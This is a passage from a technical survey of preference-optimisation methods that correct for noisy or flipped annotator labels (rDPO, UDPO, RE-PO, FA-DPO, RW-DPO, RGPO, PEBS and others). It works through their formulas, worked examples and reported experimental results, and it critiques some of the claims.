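rDPO leaves some of the noise in place when ε is set too low and exaggerates the preference when ε is set too high. In this example, setting ε too high causes the larger error. Setting it 0.1 too low understates the 70% preference by 5 percentage points, setting it 0.1 too high overstates the preference by 10, and setting it 0.2 too high turns the preference into certainty.

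The same ε has opposite effects in cDPO and rDPO, which makes the two losses easy to misuse. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library describes a single argument, label_smoothing, that sets ε for both. The names also cause confusion, as *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) calls a label-smoothed, cDPO-style formula rDPO.

### Unbiased DPO

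Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, adjust the model's prediction instead of the loss. If the model's probability for the clean label is σ(m), its probability for the recorded label should be (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). Their Unbiased DPO (UDPO) loss is

UDPO loss = −log[(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)], with a = ε / (1 − ε).

This is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label plus a constant, log(1 − ε), which does not affect training. *Provably Robust DPO* had already given the same likelihood in 2024 and criticised it as biased.

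The disagreement is about what "unbiased" means. On average, the rDPO loss equals the clean loss at every margin. The UDPO loss does not, but its minimum is at the clean preference, given the correct ε and enough data. Both losses have the same best-fitting probability, (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), whenever that falls between 0 and 1. They differ in how strongly each pair affects the updates during training, as the table shows for ε = 0.2.

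| Loss | m = −5 | m = −2 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| cDPO | 0.79 | 0.68 | −0.08 | −0.19 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 1.21 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| UDPO | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

UDPO is the only one of the four whose pull fades when the model strongly contradicts the label. At m = −2, the model gives the recorded label a 12% chance of matching the clean preference. Accounting for a 20% flip rate raises the chance that the label is correct to 35%, and the pull is the difference between these probabilities, 0.23. At m = −5, the model implies that the label is almost certainly a flip, so the label has almost no effect.

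This protects against the remaining flipped labels when a model has learned the right pattern. But if a model has confidently learned something false, the labels that contradict it will do little to correct it. The strongest pull is 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and only 0.10 at ε = 0.4, so Wang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version, α-UDPO, whose strongest pull is always 1.

They argue that UDPO is safer than the older losses because overestimating the flip rate ε does no harm, whereas a poor choice of ε can make cDPO or rDPO worse than plain DPO. In a simulation, they repeatedly sampled labels for one pair, with flip rates of 20% and 40%. Confidence in the correct preference settled at 80% and 60% under the plain loss, but correctly approached certainty in both cases under UDPO set for a 40% flip rate.

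It was right because their theory assumes that the true preference on every pair is certain (p = 1), and the guarantee fails without that assumption. UDPO has the same best-fitting probability as rDPO, so in the earlier example it would also turn a 70% preference into 80% if ε were set at 0.3, and into certainty at 0.4. Overestimating ε is harmless for a question of fact with one right answer, but not for a question on which 30% of careful annotators would disagree with the rest.

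### How much noise plain DPO tolerates

A correction is worth making only if the flips do real damage. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) examines how often a model trained without correction ranks new pairs wrongly. The analysis covers DPO, which uses a logistic loss, and two related methods, IPO with a squared loss and SLiC with a hinge loss.

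The analysis represents each prompt by its embedding, the vector that a language model computes just before choosing its next token. The embeddings form two clusters, according to which of two answers is better. Early in training, the boundary that the model draws between the clusters depends on the difference between the average embeddings of the two labelled groups. Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies this difference by 1 − 2ε on average, which shortens it but doesn't change its direction. With enough data, the model therefore still draws the boundary in nearly the right place.

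Im and Li prove that if the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error rate stays close to zero until ε is within roughly √(log N / N) of one half, where N is the number of training pairs, and then rises almost linearly to 50%, which is guessing. The number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), where γ measures how tight the clusters are. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies it by nine, the same ratio as in the bound for rDPO, and halving γ multiplies it by four.

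Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. Im and Li fine-tuned the model on two sets of statements from Anthropic's behavioural evaluations and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up well on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average embeddings of the two groups were 18.3 units apart. On "desire to remove safety precautions", where the distance was 5.1, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups more widely in both sets and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model did worse on both counts. Noise tolerance therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset. A developer can measure the separation before training to judge whether a correction is likely to help.

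These results come from an easier problem than most preference training. The theory treats each answer as a single token, and the experiments used answers of at most six tokens, so long free-form responses may not form two neat clusters. Im and Li avoided HH-RLHF because earlier work had put its noise at 25–30%, well above the 0.1 setting that worked best for rDPO on the same dataset. Their error rate also measures only how answers are ranked, so it doesn't capture the weakened preferences that rDPO and UDPO are designed to correct.

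### When flips depend on the pair

The main objection to all these losses is that real errors are not uniform and depend on what the annotator is reading. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and careless or hostile annotators among the causes of label noise, and none of these would produce the same flip rate everywhere. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) instead lets the flip probability vary from pair to pair, and *ROPO* includes tests on both random flips and four more practical kinds of noise.

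When flip rates differ between labels, Im and Li expect their result to hold with the average rate if each label flips independently, though they expect more errors if the flips fall in the worst possible places. Wang and colleagues suggest setting ε at least as high as the highest flip rate on any pair. But if a pair is so difficult that annotators do no better than chance, its flip rate is close to 0.5. At ε = 0.5, a equals 1 and the UDPO loss is zero at every margin, so the model would learn nothing.

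Flips that mostly go in one direction are a more serious problem. Suppose response A is plain and correct, response B is polished but contains a subtle error, and 60% of annotators would prefer A on careful judgement. Of the annotators who would prefer A, 30% miss the error and choose B, while only 5% of those who would prefer B choose A by mistake. Overall, 20% of labels are flipped, and 44% of all labels favour A. Plain DPO would learn a 56% preference for B. With ε set to the true overall flip rate of 0.2, rDPO and UDPO would raise that preference to 60%.

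## Inferring which individual labels are wrong

A careless click on an easy pair and a close call on a hard one are different events, but rDPO and UDPO assign them the same flip rate. RE-PO, FA-DPO and RW-DPO instead let the flip probability vary. All three use the same likelihood as UDPO, with a pair's own flip probability ε_i in place of ε:

P(recorded label) = (1 − ε_i) σ(m) + ε_i σ(−m).

A single label is not enough to estimate the probability that it was flipped, so each method needs another source of information. RE-PO uses the same annotator's other labels, and FA-DPO uses pairs with similar features. RW-DPO assumes that most labels are right and penalises exceptions.

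### From a margin to the chance that a label is correct

RE-PO (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization) uses expectation–maximisation (EM) to infer whether each recorded label is correct. EM alternates between guessing these hidden facts and re-estimating the model that depends on them. Each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that their label matches the preference they would have recorded without error, so their flip rate is 1 − η.

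The method of Cao and colleagues starts by combining the current margin with the current reliability through Bayes' rule:

P(label correct) = σ(m) η / [σ(m) η + σ(−m)(1 − η)].

If an annotator has η = 0.9 and the model contradicts their label with m = −2, the label could have arisen in two ways. Either the annotator is right and the model is wrong, with probability 0.119 × 0.9 = 0.107, or the model is right and the annotator is wrong, with probability 0.881 × 0.1 = 0.088. The probability that the label is correct is therefore 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.088), or 55%.

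Next, the method trains the language model on both directions of the pair, weighting the recorded label by 0.55 and its reverse by 0.45, which is the same as using a soft label of 0.55. The pull towards the chosen response is 0.55 − 0.12 = 0.43, about half of plain DPO's 0.88.

Finally, the method re-estimates the annotator's reliability, η, as the average chance that their labels are correct. In practice, it moves η a tenth of the way towards that average in each batch. If the average is 0.70, η falls from 0.90 to 0.88, and the chance that the label in the example is correct falls from 55% to 50%.

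As long as η is above one half, the chance that a label is correct exceeds σ(m), so the update for that pair shrinks but never changes sign. The formula therefore doesn't quite support Cao and colleagues' claim that the update turns towards the rejected response when this chance approaches 0. Each training step is identical to a UDPO step with ε = 1 − η. RE-PO adds an estimate of the flip rate, which can differ between annotators if the dataset identifies them. The data for the main experiments did not identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one annotator.

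They prove that the reliability estimate converges to the true value from any starting point between 0 and 1 if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They also tested the estimate on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by randomly flipping some UltraFeedback preference labels and treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimates closely followed the true reliability, even when one of two simulated annotators got steadily worse while the other stayed the same. But the method assumes that errors are random flips, so the test doesn't show how well it works with other kinds of error.

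### Predicting flips from features of the pair

FA-DPO, the method that Xu and colleagues propose in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predicts ε_i with a logistic regression on six features. These are the average and the absolute difference of three quantities across the two responses:

- **Length:** longer responses demand more of an annotator's attention.
- **Log-probability under the model:** text that the model finds unlikely (high perplexity) tends to be harder to read.
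- **Implicit reward:** the difference shows how clearly the model separates the two responses.

Training begins with a warm-up that fits the regression using the model's early predictions. It then alternates between the regression and the language model, for example with 20 batches for the first followed by 50 for the second. Both are trained to minimise the same loss, the negative logarithm of the likelihood above.

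FA-DPO can reverse a label because the regression can predict a flip probability above one half. The table shows the pull towards the recorded choice for several values of ε_i.

| Flip probability ε_i | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.23 |

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on label flips that depended on the preference pair. They generated flip probabilities with a randomly initialised logistic model and reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8, adjusting the model to control how many labels were reversed. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, Pythia-1B trained with plain DPO ranked 52% of clean test pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. FA-DPO reached 71%, and the best other method reached 54%.

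The test favours FA-DPO because the flips came from the same type of model that FA-DPO fits. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but a near-deterministic rule based on the pair's features is still much easier to learn than scattered human mistakes. FA-DPO's accuracy was higher with 40% of labels reversed than with 10%. The result without added flips is more relevant to real data, and there FA-DPO reached 73% accuracy, compared with 68% for plain DPO.

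All six features stay the same when the two responses swap places. FA-DPO can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes on long pairs, but not that their mistakes favour the longer response. This matters when errors go in one direction, as in the earlier example of a polished response with a subtle error, where a true flip rate of 20% cut support for the correct response from 60% to 44%. A flip probability that applies equally in both directions would have to be 80% to recover the original 60%.

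### A penalised weight for every pair

RW-DPO, the method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, fits a separate weight w_i = 1 − ε_i to every pair and penalises each weight below 1. With u = −log w_i, which is 0 for a fully trusted label and grows as trust falls, the penalty is

P = λu − u²/(2a) for u ≤ aλ, and P = aλ²/2 for larger u.

Statisticians call this the minimax concave penalty. Its initial slope of λ keeps a weight at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough. The penalty then flattens, so it is finite for a full reversal (w_i = 0). If it kept its initial slope, it would be infinite there.

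RW-DPO alternates between updating each pair's weight with a formula and updating the language model with weighted DPO steps. Margins grow during training, so a fixed threshold would flag more and more pairs. RW-DPO therefore divides each margin by a robust measure of the margins' spread. In the first pass, it lowers a pair's weight only if this standardised margin is below −c, where c = log(1 + λ).

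For instance, with c = 1, a pair with a standardised margin of −2 receives a weight of 0.73 in the first pass. If the penalty is flat for all weights below 0.3, repeated updates at the same margin take the weight to 0 and reverse the label. If it is flat only below 0.005, the weight settles at about 0.71, and even the most strongly contradicted pair keeps a weight of 0.61. The language-model experiments used 0.005, which reduces the influence of suspect labels without reversing any.

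### How many flips the weights can find

Even perfect knowledge of the rewards would not reveal every flip, because a flip on a close pair looks just like the ordinary variation that the Bradley–Terry model allows. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* considers a label that is equally likely to be intact or reversed. The best possible guess about whether that one label was reversed is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|g|), where g is the true reward gap. The error is 38% at a gap of 0.5, 12% at a gap of 2 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. Identifying every flip among 20,000 pairs would require a gap of about 10 on every pair.

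The simulations are consistent with this limit. They replace the language model with a linear reward function, so the true rewards and the flipped labels are known. The table shows RW-DPO's results when the simulation flipped 5% or 10% of labels, all on pairs with a reward gap of at least a given size.

| Minimum gap on flipped pairs | Flips flagged | Correct labels flagged | Share of flags that are flips |
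|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 1.2% | 83% |
| 2.5 | 87% | 1.1% | 87% |
| 3.5 | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| 4.5 | 98% | 0.5% | 94% |

At a minimum gap of 3.5, a rival method called PLC-DPO found 99% of the flips, but only 35% of its flags were right.

Flips are harder to find when they depend on a feature. In another set of simulations, the features had skewed distributions, and labels were more likely to flip as a feature unrelated to quality increased. Such flips change the direction of the fitted preference, meaning the relative importance the model gives each feature. The next table shows the average angle between the fitted and true directions. With clean labels, the angle was 9°.

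| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | One flip rate for all pairs | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° | 14° |
| 20% | 24° | 22° | 22° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° | 36° |
| 40% | 58° | 58° | 59° |

With 40% of labels flipped, no method recovered the true direction. At lower rates, RW-DPO did slightly better than plain DPO but almost the same as UDPO's likelihood, which uses a single flip rate. Weighting each pair separately therefore added little, even against the kind of error it might have been expected to handle best.

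RW-DPO also finds a far smaller share of flipped labels when training a language model than in the simulations. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with some labels flipped at random. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others. Only 24% of its flags were correct when 10% of labels were flipped, rising to 50% when 30% of labels were flipped. Random flagging would be correct about half as often. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real mistakes by GPT-4, because the researchers counted all of its original labels as correct.

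### Relabelling with a reward model

A developer can correct the dataset before DPO training instead of adjusting labels during it. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) does this by combining a reward model with a small amount of human labelling. The initial labels come from a general-purpose language model, so the procedure mainly corrects that model's mistakes.

They train a reward model on the machine's labels, then sort the pairs by how much higher it scores the chosen response than the rejected one. Pairs at the top fit the patterns the reward model has learned, and pairs at the bottom contradict them. Plotted in order, the reward differences form a curve that falls steeply, levels off and then falls steeply again. The first bend, called the elbow, marks the end of the group whose labels the reward model strongly supports.

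Reversing the sign of the reward difference at the elbow gives the "reflection point". If the elbow is at +3, for example, the reflection point is at −3. The procedure reverses labels below this point without human review. It assumes that a large negative difference is as strong evidence that a label is wrong as an equally large positive difference is that a label is right. Human annotators start at the reflection point and work upwards, through the pairs on which the reward model's predictions are less certain. Their corrections and machine labels that are probably right form the training set for the next reward model, and the cycle repeats.

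On HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the procedure produced labels about as accurate as full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort. However, the human labels are the only evidence that doesn't come from the models themselves. The reward model learns from the labels it later scores, so if the labelling model makes a mistake consistently, the reward model will learn it as a strong pattern and rank those labels at the top. Before the first round, users check a sample from the top of the ranking, but it contains less than 0.1% of the data. The check could reveal a major misunderstanding of the task but would probably miss a bias that affects only some topics.

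### Learning weights from a second objective

Bilevel weighting gives more weight to a labelled pair if training on that pair improves the model by some separate measure. It is called bilevel because it nests one problem inside another. The inner problem trains the language model on weighted pairs, and the outer problem chooses weights that make the resulting model do well on the separate measure.

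Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) explain in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* why positive weights can undo the effect of flips even though they never reverse a label. If 88% of annotators would prefer the first response and random flips reduce its share of the labels to 73%, the odds in its favour fall from 7.4 to 2.7. Giving labels for the first response 2.75 times the weight of labels for the second restores the original odds. The right ratio is hard to find without knowing the true preference.

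Their method, PACMR-DPO, uses a small neural network to set the weights. The network receives the sum and the difference of the two implicit rewards. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Make a trial update to the language model with the current weights.
2. Measure the trial model's performance on the outer objective.
3. Adjust the weight network to favour pairs whose updates would improve that performance.
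4. Discard the trial update and make a real one with the new weights.

Computing the third step exactly would take a great deal of computation for a large model. Qu and colleagues approximate it by shifting the model's parameters slightly in two opposite directions and comparing each pair's loss between the two shifted versions.

The outer objective can be accuracy on a small set of trusted labels. PACMR-DPO needs no trusted labels because its outer objective tests whether the model's preference stays the same when the prompt is reworded. It rewords the prompt by translating it from English into Chinese and back, which should preserve the meaning, and leaves the two responses unchanged. If the model is at least 60% confident about which response is better for the original prompt, its choice becomes a temporary label, or pseudo-label. The outer objective then penalises the model for disagreeing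 with that label on the reworded prompt.

In tests with Llama-2-7B and randomly flipped labels, the learned weights separated flipped pairs from intact ones, but less well as noise increased. The table shows the average weights.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Intact pairs | Flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
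| HH-RLHF | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

At 40% noise on HH-RLHF, the weights are almost equal, so the method barely distinguishes wrong labels from correct ones. Consistency is also weak evidence that a preference is correct, because a model that always favours the longer response will usually make the same choice after the prompt is reworded.

### When an early mistake confirms itself

In all these methods, the evidence against a label comes at least partly from a model trained on the same labels. If that model makes an early mistake, the method may treat the labels that would correct it as wrong.

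How serious this is depends on what the method does with a suspect label. Suppose that eight of ten labels on similar pairs are correct, but the model confidently ranks the pairs the wrong way. The table shows the total pull of the ten labels, where a positive number is a pull towards the correct ranking.

| Treatment of contradicted labels | Model wrong by a margin of 3 | Model wrong by a margin of 5 |
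|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| RE-PO with η = 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Full reversal | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Plain DPO corrects the mistake quickly. RE-PO with a fixed reliability corrects it at about a quarter of that speed in the first case and a twentieth in the second. Reversal makes the mistake worse, because the eight correct labels now push the model further in the wrong direction.

Re-estimating an annotator's reliability can make RE-PO reinforce a model's errors instead of slowly correcting them. Suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time, but the model stays wrong by a margin of 3 on all of their pairs. The reliability estimate would eventually settle at 17%, and RE-PO would treat most of the annotator's labels as flipped. In practice, the model also changes while the estimate falls, so the outcome depends on which changes faster. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned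 starting model could lead the method to trust wrong labels. They didn't see this happen, but they always started from models that had already learned to follow instructions.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by memorising every label, including the flipped ones. Its margin is then positive on every pair, so the margins give no evidence of any flips. If its probabilities exactly match the noisy labels, RE-PO's reliability estimate rises to 100%.

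### Warm-up, fixed targets and trusted labels

Warm-up delays the correction until the model's margins are somewhat informative. Language models tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so there should be a period when the margins help identify flipped labels. In the language-model experiments, RW-DPO uses plain DPO for the first 7% of updates.

FA-DPO provides the clearest test of warm-up. Xu and colleagues trained it on HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF whose chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart, after flipping 20% of the labels. Across three training schedules, accuracy was 77–85% without the warm-up and 97–99% with it. However, this warm-up mainly trains the flip model, so the result does not show how long a language model should train before its margins become reliable. RW-DPO's flags were also more accurate after two epochs (passes through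 the data) than after one, but the one-epoch run used a looser threshold, which would probably have lowered accuracy anyway.

Warm-up cannot help if the labels mislead the model. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes a case in which annotators' errors lead plain DPO to learn a false preference. RW-DPO then stays close to that preference, because the labels that fit the true one look like errors. This can happen even if most labels are correct.

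RE-PO calculates the probability that a label is correct from the model's own margin, then stops gradients through that probability while it updates the model. If training could also change the probability, the model could bring the loss close to zero by becoming extremely confident in either direction, right or wrong. PACMR-DPO holds its pseudo-labels fixed for a similar reason, so that the weight network can't improve its objective by changing the labels it is evaluated against. But both methods recalculate these targets as training continues, so a confident mistake carries over into the next round. Qu and colleagues do not report results without the stopped gradient, so its practical benefit is unknown.

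Of these remedies, only trusted labels add new information, but the evidence for them is mixed. Qu and colleagues compared PACMR-DPO with an otherwise identical version that used clean labels for the outer objective. PACMR-DPO had the higher win rate in four of six comparisons. They suggest that a small clean set may not represent the full range of preferences.

How a method uses trusted labels also matters. The RW-DPO simulations set aside a fifth of the comparisons with clean labels, but every method used them only to choose its settings. With 40% feature-dependent flips, the fitted directions were still off by at least 58°. Training on four times as many clean labels gave an error of 9°. Because the error from clean labels usually halves when the sample is four times as large, training on the clean fifth alone might have given an error of roughly 18°. When label errors follow a pattern,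 a small trusted set may therefore be more useful for training than for tuning a correction.

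## Estimating how reliable each annotator is

RE-PO, FA-DPO and RW-DPO assess each label partly with a model trained on the same labels. When several people vote on the same pair, their votes provide evidence that doesn't depend on that model. An annotator who often disagrees with several others who mostly agree with each other probably makes more mistakes. Statistical models use this pattern to estimate each annotator's reliability and the correct labels together, even when no pair has a known correct label.

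### Reliability from agreement rates

Suppose that there are no ties, that each annotator has a fixed probability η of picking the better response, and that annotators make mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A satisfies

2A − 1 = (2η₁ − 1)(2η₂ − 1).

Estimating reliability from agreement rates takes at least three annotators, because two give only one equation for two unknowns, while three give three equations for three unknowns. If the first and second agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, their reliabilities are 90%, 80% and 70%. Reliabilities of 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, so we also have to assume that annotators are usually right.

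Independence matters more in practice. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which estimates the reliability of language models that answer the same questions, assumes that their votes are independent once the true answer is fixed. If the second and third annotators share a source of error and therefore agree on 80% of pairs instead of 62%, the same equations give reliabilities of 75%, 97% and 82%. The first annotator, who is actually the best of the three, then appears to be the worst.

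*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) applies a similar idea to larger crowds. It estimates reliabilities from the covariance matrix of the annotators' labels, which records how strongly each annotator's votes vary with everyone else's.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard model comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimates error rates in patient records when the true answers are unknown. The model replaces the single reliability with a confusion matrix for each annotator. For preference pairs, this is a three-by-three table that gives the probability of each vote (A, tie or B) for each possible truth. The table can represent habits that a single number can't, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is difficult. The model also has a prior, which is the overall share of pairs in each of the three categories.

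As in RE-PO, EM fits the model in two alternating steps. The expectation step calculates the probability of each possible truth for each pair:

P(truth is t, given the votes) ∝ P(t) × C₁(t, v₁) × C₂(t, v₂) × …

Here P(t) is the prior, v_j is annotator j's vote, and C_j(t, v_j) is the probability that annotator j casts that vote when the truth is t. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 vote for A, while annotator 3, who is much more accurate, votes for B.

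| Truth | Prior | Annotator 1 votes A | Annotator 2 votes A | Annotator 3 votes B | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.0084 | 15% |
| Tie | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.0060 | 10% |
| B is better | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.0432 | 75% |

A majority vote would choose A, but the model gives B a probability of 75%. Annotator 3 rarely votes for B when A is better, whereas the other two often vote for A when B is better.

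The maximisation step re-estimates the confusion matrices and the prior, using these probabilities as fractional counts. Suppose B is better on an expected 40 of annotator 1's other pairs, and the annotator voted for A on 12 of them. The new pair adds 0.75 to both numbers, so the estimated chance that annotator 1 votes for A when B is better is 12.75 / 40.75, or 31%. The new prior is the average of the probabilities across all pairs. Each round fits the votes at least as well as the last, but EM can stop at a local optimum.

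*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) compared six models of annotation and noted that such models had proven better than majority voting at identifying correct labels. The gain depends on how much annotators differ, because if they all make the same kinds of mistake at the same rate, there is little basis for favouring one vote over another.

The basic model doesn't account for how hard each pair is, so an annotator who happens to receive difficult pairs can look unreliable. GLAD, an extension described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), models the probability of a correct label as σ(ability × easiness), with one ability value per annotator and one easiness value per item.

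### From votes to DPO pairs

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use the Dawid–Skene model to prepare data for DPO. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), gives each pair its most probable label and drops pairs labelled as ties. It then weights the DPO loss on each remaining pair by how much reliable annotators agree.

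An annotator's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their confusion matrix, which are the probabilities of a correct vote for each truth. Someone whose votes have nothing to do with the truth scores one third. To weight a pair, RGPO ignores tie votes and calculates P, the share of the voters' total reliability that supports one of the responses. The weight is

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), s = 1 − H, weight = ½ (1 + tanh(s / λ)).

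H is the entropy of the vote, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. The constant λ is normally 1. With five equally reliable annotators, a 3–2 vote gives P = 0.6, H = 0.971 and s = 0.029, so the weight is 0.51. A 5–0 vote gives s = 1 and a weight of 0.88.

| Vote | s | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
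| 2–2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Because s is never negative, the weight never falls below one half. Whatever the value of λ, a fully contested pair keeps half weight and a unanimous pair counts at most twice as much. In one example from MultiPref, annotators split 2–2 over two lists of ways to keep food warm. RGPO kept the pair and labelled response A the winner.

The weight can also disagree with the label, because the label comes from multiplying the evidence from each vote, while the weight comes from adding up reliability scores. In the earlier example, suppose the reliability scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.85. The model gives B a probability of 75%, but the annotators who voted for A account for 54% of the total reliability, so the pair gets a weight of only 0.50.

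### Relabelling matters more than weighting

Huang and colleagues tested the two parts of RGPO separately by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref. A language model compared the resulting responses with those of a GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks. The AlpacaEval figures below adjust for response length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
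| DPO on majority labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weighting only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Relabelling only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Relabelling alone produced more than half of the gain on both benchmarks, while weighting alone made almost no difference on one and scored slightly below plain DPO on the other. Weighting the relabelled data gained a further 0.8 and 1.2 points. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, 1.2 points is six prompts, so this gain could easily be chance.

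The tests of the weight formula are also unclear. Using s itself as the weight, which gives contested pairs almost no weight, produced an AlpacaEval win rate of 35.5%, no better than plain DPO. The highest win rate, 39.1%, came at λ = 3, where the weights are nearly uniform. The best Arena-Hard score was at λ = 1, and scores on neither benchmark changed smoothly as λ increased.

Relabelling also removes pairs. Majority voting found ties in 12% of MultiPref pairs and the Dawid–Skene model in 29%, so RGPO trained on about 19% fewer pairs. Huang and colleagues credit RGPO with making training more efficient, but the smaller dataset explains the 19% drop in time per epoch. They did not test whether the benefit came from correcting labels or from dropping unclear pairs. As a partial check, they removed the 4% of annotations that annotators had marked as unconfident or guesses and trained plain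 DPO on the rest. This raised the Arena-Hard win rate to 45.2%, close to the result for relabelling, but raised the AlpacaEval win rate only to 36.1%.

Cao and colleagues also tested RE-PO on MultiPref, estimating a separate reliability for each annotator. The same Llama model had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 41.1% with RE-PO, compared with 36.7% with plain DPO. Because the training set-ups differ, we can't conclude from the larger gain that RE-PO's estimates are better.

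RGPO's second dataset, HelpSteer2, has no annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated all first judgements on a pair as coming from one annotator, all second judgements as coming from another, and so on. This gave six "annotators" with reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence of real differences in annotation behaviour. But Zhang and colleagues describe HelpSteer2 pairs as having three to five annotators, so only some pairs have the later judgements. The scores may therefore differ because of which pairs received extra judgements rather than who made them.

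### Annotators with few labels

On MultiPref, most annotators had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, but a few scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that these low scores came mainly from people who had labelled very few pairs. RGPO uses the scores without adjustment, although statisticians usually pull estimates based on little data towards the group average, a technique called shrinkage.

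Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to a related problem. When people rate responses from 0 to 100, some are generous, some are harsh, and some use only part of the scale. PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a straight line that converts its score r into each rater's own scale:

rating = a_j × r + b_j + error.

The slope a_j measures how strongly rater j's ratings respond to the model's score, and the offset b_j measures how generous the rater is. PEBS first fits both by ordinary regression, then shrinks each one separately. For the slope,

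shrunk a_j = ω_j × fitted a_j + (1 − ω_j) × average a, with ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j).

τ² is the estimated variance of true slopes across raters, and V_j is the sampling variance of rater j's fitted slope, which falls as the number of ratings grows. On PRISM, the estimated variance of the offsets is 115.7 and the errors have a standard deviation of 23.5 points. A rater with 6 ratings therefore gets an offset weight of about 0.56, and one with 144 ratings gets 0.97. If both appear to be 20 points more generous than average, PEBS treats the first as 11 points more generous and the second as 19.

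Raj tested PEBS by predicting held-out ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants, each with at least six ratings. The table shows the root-mean-square error of these predictions.

| Calibration | Error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.7 |
| PEBS | 23.3 |

PEBS's error is 8.6% lower than the single line's. The reduction falls to 7.6% when the test uses each person's latest ratings, and to 5.9% when it leaves out whole conversations. On this last test, a rival method, P-GenRM, reduces the error by 8.1%. Most of PEBS's improvement comes from estimating how generous each rater is. Shrinking the offsets alone reduces the error by 7.5%, and this kind of gain appears even when the reward model's scores are shuffled.

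PEBS can change how strong a preference appears, but it can't identify a flipped label. When one rater compares two responses, the rater's offset cancels, and a positive slope can't change which response scores higher. PEBS and the single line therefore both ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly.

Raj also relabelled PRISM pairs with the corrected scores and trained DPO models on the relabelled pairs. Accuracy on pairs from unseen users rose by 8.8 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 12.9 for Mistral-7B. But if PEBS preserves the reward model's ranking, the uncorrected reward model should produce nearly the same labels. The gain therefore seems to come from relabelling with a reward model, and Raj does not report a comparison that would isolate the effect of PEBS.

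Shrinkage can also make predictions worse. PEBS increased the error for 28% of the PRISM participants, typically because it can pull people with genuinely unusual scales too far towards the average. With about three ratings per person, it did worse overall than the single line, and it did better only with five or more. Demographic data would not make up for having so few ratings. Of the six characteristics that Raj tested, only gender was reliably related to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

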